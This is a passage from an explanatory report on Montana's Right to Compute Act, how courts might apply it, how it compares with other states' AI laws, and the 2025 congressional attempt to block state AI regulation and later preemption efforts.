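 The checks on cloud customers would have the worst, since they burden people who have given no sign of planning harm.

The outcome for the shutdown requirement is harder to predict. Zolnikov's original bill had one for AI in critical infrastructure, and the Montana Legislature's copy of the amendment that removed it lists him as its requester. A challenger could argue that Montana has already decided a written policy is enough. But the amendment concerned the operators of facilities such as power plants, and a court might well treat the developer of a frontier model differently. Even Barkley and Chinault accept "human override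 mechanisms" for AI in especially sensitive settings.

If Montana copied Colorado's Act, a court would first have to decide whether it restricts computing at all. The employer in the example can keep its ranking software if it does the paperwork. But Montana's definition of government actions includes a "condition" or "test" that restricts the intended use of a computational resource, so a court could rule either way.

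If the court did apply the test, preventing discrimination would probably count as a compelling interest. It is not on Montana's list, but the list is open-ended, and the US Supreme Court accepted a state's interest in ending sex discrimination as compelling in *Roberts v. United States Jaycees* (1984). The challenger would mainly argue that existing civil rights law is a less restrictive alternative. Barkley and Chinault make a similar point, citing federal agencies and state attorneys general who have said that existing laws apply to automated decisions.

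The weakness in that argument is that a rejected applicant may never learn that software ranked her low, and so couldn't sue over it. Notices and explanations address this problem, so they would have a good chance of surviving a challenge. Annual impact assessments would be more vulnerable, because a company must repeat them even when earlier ones found nothing wrong. A challenger would surely point out that Colorado's own replacement kept the notices and dropped the assessments.

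Zolnikov's disagreement with a law like Colorado's may be mostly about its breadth. He co-sponsored a bill on AI in health insurance decisions, a subject that falls within two of the eight fields Colorado's law covers.

### Which model other states have followed

States seeking to regulate frontier models have had more success with disclosure rules than with SB 1047's stricter approach. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Colorado's 2024 Act has been a less successful model. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Connecticut has a newer law whose first obligations began on 1 October 2026. Mills reports that one of its requirements is for employers to disclose whether AI played a part in layoffs when they file federally required layoff notices.

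Supporters of the Montana approach can use ALEC's model *Right to Compute Act*, which repeats most of Montana's law word for word, including the preamble. It even refers to "sections 1 through 7" in places, although it has nine. But it leaves out Montana's duty to write a risk management policy for critical infrastructure. The model still lists such policies as a compelling interest, so a state that adopts it may require them later. Bills in Ohio and South Carolina do include the duty, according to Barkley and Chinault.

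New Hampshire came closest to passing a second right-to-compute law. Representative Keith Ammon first proposed a constitutional amendment, which the House killed, and then an ordinary bill, HB 1124, which added privacy to the rights that supposedly imply a right to compute. At a hearing, Ammon had an AI tool testify aloud to the committee. NetChoice, a tech industry group, supported the bill in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026) and argued that strict scrutiny would still let the state prevent fraud and protect minors from deepfakes. ALEC Action, ALEC's advocacy arm, wrote in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* that the bill would make New Hampshire the second state with such a law.

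The House committee backed HB 1124 by 15 votes to 0, and the full House passed it by voice vote on 11 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). It then went to the Republican-controlled Senate. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records a Senate vote on 14 May and lists the bill as sent to interim study, which ended its chances of passing that session.

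## The 2025 proposal to stop states enforcing AI laws

Five weeks after Zolnikov's Act took effect, the US House of Representatives voted for a much blunter limit on state AI laws. Section 43201 of a Republican budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Zolnikov's only known remark about Congress overriding the states was a response to this *federal moratorium*.

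### From the House to a 99–1 vote

The House text barred states, and their cities and counties, from enforcing any existing or new law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The definitions were broad, as Haykel (2025) showed in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a white paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned against the moratorium. An automated decision system could be any process based on statistics or data analytics that produced a score or recommendation to influence a human decision, which might include traditional credit scoring.

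The text exempted three kinds of law:

- laws mainly meant to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed up its deployment, for instance by simplifying permits
- laws that treat AI in the same way as other technology, and requirements that come from federal law
- provisions that carry criminal penalties

A state could therefore still have prosecuted someone who used AI to commit fraud, or applied an ordinary discrimination law to an employer's software. Colorado's AI Act fell outside the exemptions, and Haykel thought the moratorium would probably void it.

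The bill passed the House on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025), so one member switching from yes to no would have defeated it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later admitted that she had not known about the moratorium and would otherwise have voted no, according to StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation*.

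Republicans had put the moratorium in a reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate by a simple majority but may contain only budgetary provisions. A ban on enforcing state laws is not obviously budgetary, so Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband grants. States could still regulate AI if they gave up the money. The first Senate version also dropped the exemption for criminal penalties.

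It was unclear how much funding a state would lose if it defied the proposal. Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* cites a Politico report that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what reconciliation bills may contain, wanted the text to put only $500 million of new funding at risk. The whole broadband program was worth $42.5 billion.

At the end of June, senators considered a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years. According to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), states could have kept general laws that affected AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated the compromise with Cruz but then abandoned it. She and Maria Cantwell sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1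 early on 1 July. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium voted to remove it once the compromise had failed.

### Zolnikov's "Catch-22"

Zolnikov complained that Congress had left the states with no good option. AI News quotes him as saying of AI regulation, "They don't want states to do it," and "They refuse to do it." Congress was now considering a ban, and he asked what anyone was supposed to do about that.

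This is a fair description of the House bill, which would have suspended state laws without replacing them with federal rules. But the remark expresses frustration rather than a worked-out position. Zolnikov did not say whether he would accept preemption if Congress also wrote decent rules, or whether he would have tolerated a shorter moratorium.

AI News goes further and lists him, with Jill Cohenour and Representative Braxton Mitchell, among legislators worried about federal law overriding state authority. This is plausible, but the wording is the article's own. Its author credits ChatGPT with writing and research support, and it gives the wrong number for Mitchell's bill. It is probably a rewrite of a local newspaper report, which has not been found, because it mentions an email Mitchell sent "on Wednesday" and unanswered requests to Montana's congressional delegation. The remark seems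 to date from about Wednesday 18 June 2025, when *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (Blume, 2025) covered what appears to be the Cantwell and Blackburn press conference that AI News describes.

Zolnikov had chances to take a clearer stand. In early June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states wrote to Congress to oppose the moratorium. MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* counts 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats among them, so signing would not have set Zolnikov apart from his party. More than 290 legislators signed a similar letter in November. It is unclear whether Zolnikov signed either letter, as no record of his signature has been found. He did not sign the June 2026 letter.

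### Montana's laws under the House text

The moratorium probably would not have applied to the main part of the Right to Compute Act, which restricts governments rather than AI. Even if it had, that part could have qualified for the exemption for laws that remove legal obstacles to AI.

It is more doubtful that the moratorium would have allowed the Act's duty to write a risk management policy for critical infrastructure, because the House text specifically mentioned "documentation" among the requirements that states could not impose on AI. The duty also applies only to AI, so it is not a general law. Montana might have argued that a court should judge the Act as a whole, and that its main purpose is to free computing from regulation. The answer would have made little practical difference, because the moratorium would have prohibited enforcement and the Act names nobody to enforce the duty.

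Mitchell worried most about his own House Bill 178, which limits how Montana's governments use AI. According to the Montana Department of Labor and Industry's *AI Legislative Update*, an agency must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, or when the agency publishes AI-generated material that no responsible person has reviewed. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) shows that the Senate passed the bill 50–0, so Zolnikov voted for it. That March, he had told Yellowstone Public Radio (2025) that his own Act would work well alongside the other AI bills before the legislature.

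Mitchell said that the moratorium directly undermined HB 178, but he may have been too pessimistic. Haykel examined a New Hampshire law that stops state agencies from using AI to manipulate, discriminate against or surveil the public. The white paper rates it "unlikely" to be voided, because it does not appear to regulate AI in connection with interstate commerce. A challenger could reply that Montana buys its software from companies in other states. Haykel considered a Maine law on facial surveillance more vulnerable, partly because it also bans agreements with outside parties. Even if HB 178 had been voided, nothing in the House text required a state to use AI, so the governor could probably have told his agencies to follow the same rules.

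The moratorium may have been a greater threat to Zolnikov's consumer privacy law, which lets people opt out of profiling used to make fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. Haykel thought the moratorium might void a Texas privacy law with the same kind of opt-out, since this profiling fits the definition of an automated decision system. Most of Montana's privacy law treats AI like any other way of handling data and would have survived as a general law. The part at risk was the opt-out, which is close to the property line that Zolnikov wants around personal data.

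Montana's new criminal penalties for fabricated explicit images would have survived the House version because it exempted criminal law, but they would have been less secure under the first Senate version. The state's new protections for a person's name and likeness resemble a Tennessee law that Haykel thought might also be at risk.

### Montanans for and against

Mitchell, a legislator who describes his cause as limited government, supported "99%" of Trump's bill but hoped Congress would remove the moratorium, according to AI News. In his email, he argued that Congress should not stop states from protecting people against surveillance, censorship and manipulation by technology. These are mostly fears about what governments and large companies might do with AI.

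Barry Usher, a Republican colleague of Zolnikov's in the Montana Senate, opposed the moratorium more publicly. He was one of eight Republican state legislators at a virtual press conference in late June, where speakers argued that Congress could learn from the states. Doug Fiefia, a Utah representative who had worked at Google, called ten years "a lifetime in technology", according to Pluribus News. Raw Story's *'Reject this': State lawmakers beg Congress to ditch key megabill provision* reports that Usher also signed a bipartisan letter to Senate leaders that called the broadband version "a clear overreach".

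Governor Gianforte, a former technology executive, is not enthusiastic about regulating AI. He had signed Zolnikov's Act and said that April that "regulation tends to follow, not lead". Yet on 27 June he joined 16 other Republican governors in asking Congress to remove the moratorium. The governors supported the rest of the bill and Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. But they objected, much as Zolnikov did, that people would go without protection while they waited for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. They also objected that Congress was burying such a large change in a budget bill without a proper public debate, and Greene's admission lends some support to that objection.

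Business leaders from Montana, Idaho and Washington State took the other side. In a letter described in westernmt.news' *Mountain West Leaders to Congress*, they argued that a company working across state lines could find an AI tool legal in Montana but illegal in Washington. They thought that large companies could afford the lawyers to deal with this and small ones could not, so state laws meant to restrain Big Tech would protect it from competition. They added that federal regulators already protected consumers, and that farms, mines and energy companies might give up useful AI tools. One signer was William Junkermier, a vice president of Cerium Networks, which has offices in Billings and Helena.

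The report of their letter cites Zolnikov's Act as an example of the emerging patchwork, but the Act creates very little conflict between state laws. It requires almost nothing of private companies, so a firm that follows Washington's stricter rules in its Billings office breaks no Montana law. The firm still pays to comply with those rules and may drop a tool that Montana would have allowed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised this problem, and Montana cannot fix it by passing more permissive laws.

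Some of the Act's admirers elsewhere wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws. In May 2025 Lawfare published a piece that argued for preemption and praised Montana's Act as one of the wiser state measures. The Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* also supports both preemption and the Act. It advises states to show restraint if Congress does not impose it, and recommends right-to-compute laws as one way to do so.

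### How the moratorium differed from Zolnikov's Act

Someone whose only aim is less state regulation of AI can easily support both measures. But Zolnikov's Act is a limit Montana puts on itself, and the legislature can amend or repeal it at any session. Congress would have imposed the moratorium, and Montana has only four of its 535 members.

The two measures would also allow different laws. Suppose Montana required companies to keep their companion chatbots from encouraging teenagers to harm themselves, with civil fines for those that failed. Under Zolnikov's Act, the state could defend the rule in court by proving that it was necessary and narrowly drawn. The House text would have barred Montana from enforcing the rule for ten years, even with overwhelming evidence that it saved lives, because the rule regulates AI specifically and carries no criminal penalty.

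For general laws, however, Zolnikov's Act could be the more restrictive of the two. A school's ban on phones isn't specifically about AI, so the moratorium would not have affected it, but Zolnikov's Act might require the school to justify the ban under strict scrutiny.

The moratorium's effect on data centers is harder to determine. A document from the Senate Commerce Committee warned that it would stop states from dealing with problems caused by data centers. This seems doubtful for ordinary zoning, which regulates buildings and land, although the Senate's definition of an AI system did include hardware. Missoula's data center ordinance would therefore have had a fair chance of surviving the moratorium, but a lawsuit now challenges it under Zolnikov's Act. The state law may limit local governments' control over data centers more than the federal one would have.

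### Preemption after the vote

Congressional leaders tried again within months. In November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported that Trump called for "one Federal Standard". Congress left the measure out, and by 5 December the state securities regulators' association, NASAA (2025), was thanking congressional leaders for the omission. On 11 December Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. The order created the task force to sue states and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome, reviving part of the Senate's June plan.

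Several of the Right to Compute Act's supporters still wanted Congress to act. In January 2026 the Abundance Institute, the Goldwater Institute and Adam Thierer signed Americans for Prosperity's letter calling for temporary preemption, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). The Frontier Institute, where Zolnikov is a board member, did not sign, but that is weak evidence of its view. The White House also pressured Republican legislators directly. It called Fiefia's bill on frontier models "unfixable", and the bill died in the Utah Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator, despite having opposed the administration on this issue.

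Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would threaten Montana's laws less than the 2025 text would have, because they mostly concern how people and governments use AI. In the Americans for Responsible Innovation letter that month, state legislators feared that companies would argue in court for a broad reading of the draft to strike down other laws too. They also objected that it would override state rules without a federal framework to replace them.

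Zolnikov has made no known public statement on the defense bill, the executive order or the draft act. By September, members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI themselves, though McDaniel (2026) warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that it might take a while. Democrats then won both houses in the November midterms and will take control in January 2027, while Trump keeps his veto. The argument over preemption has continued since the election. On 2 December, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* on a debate between a technology industry representative, a privacy advocate and Fiefia.
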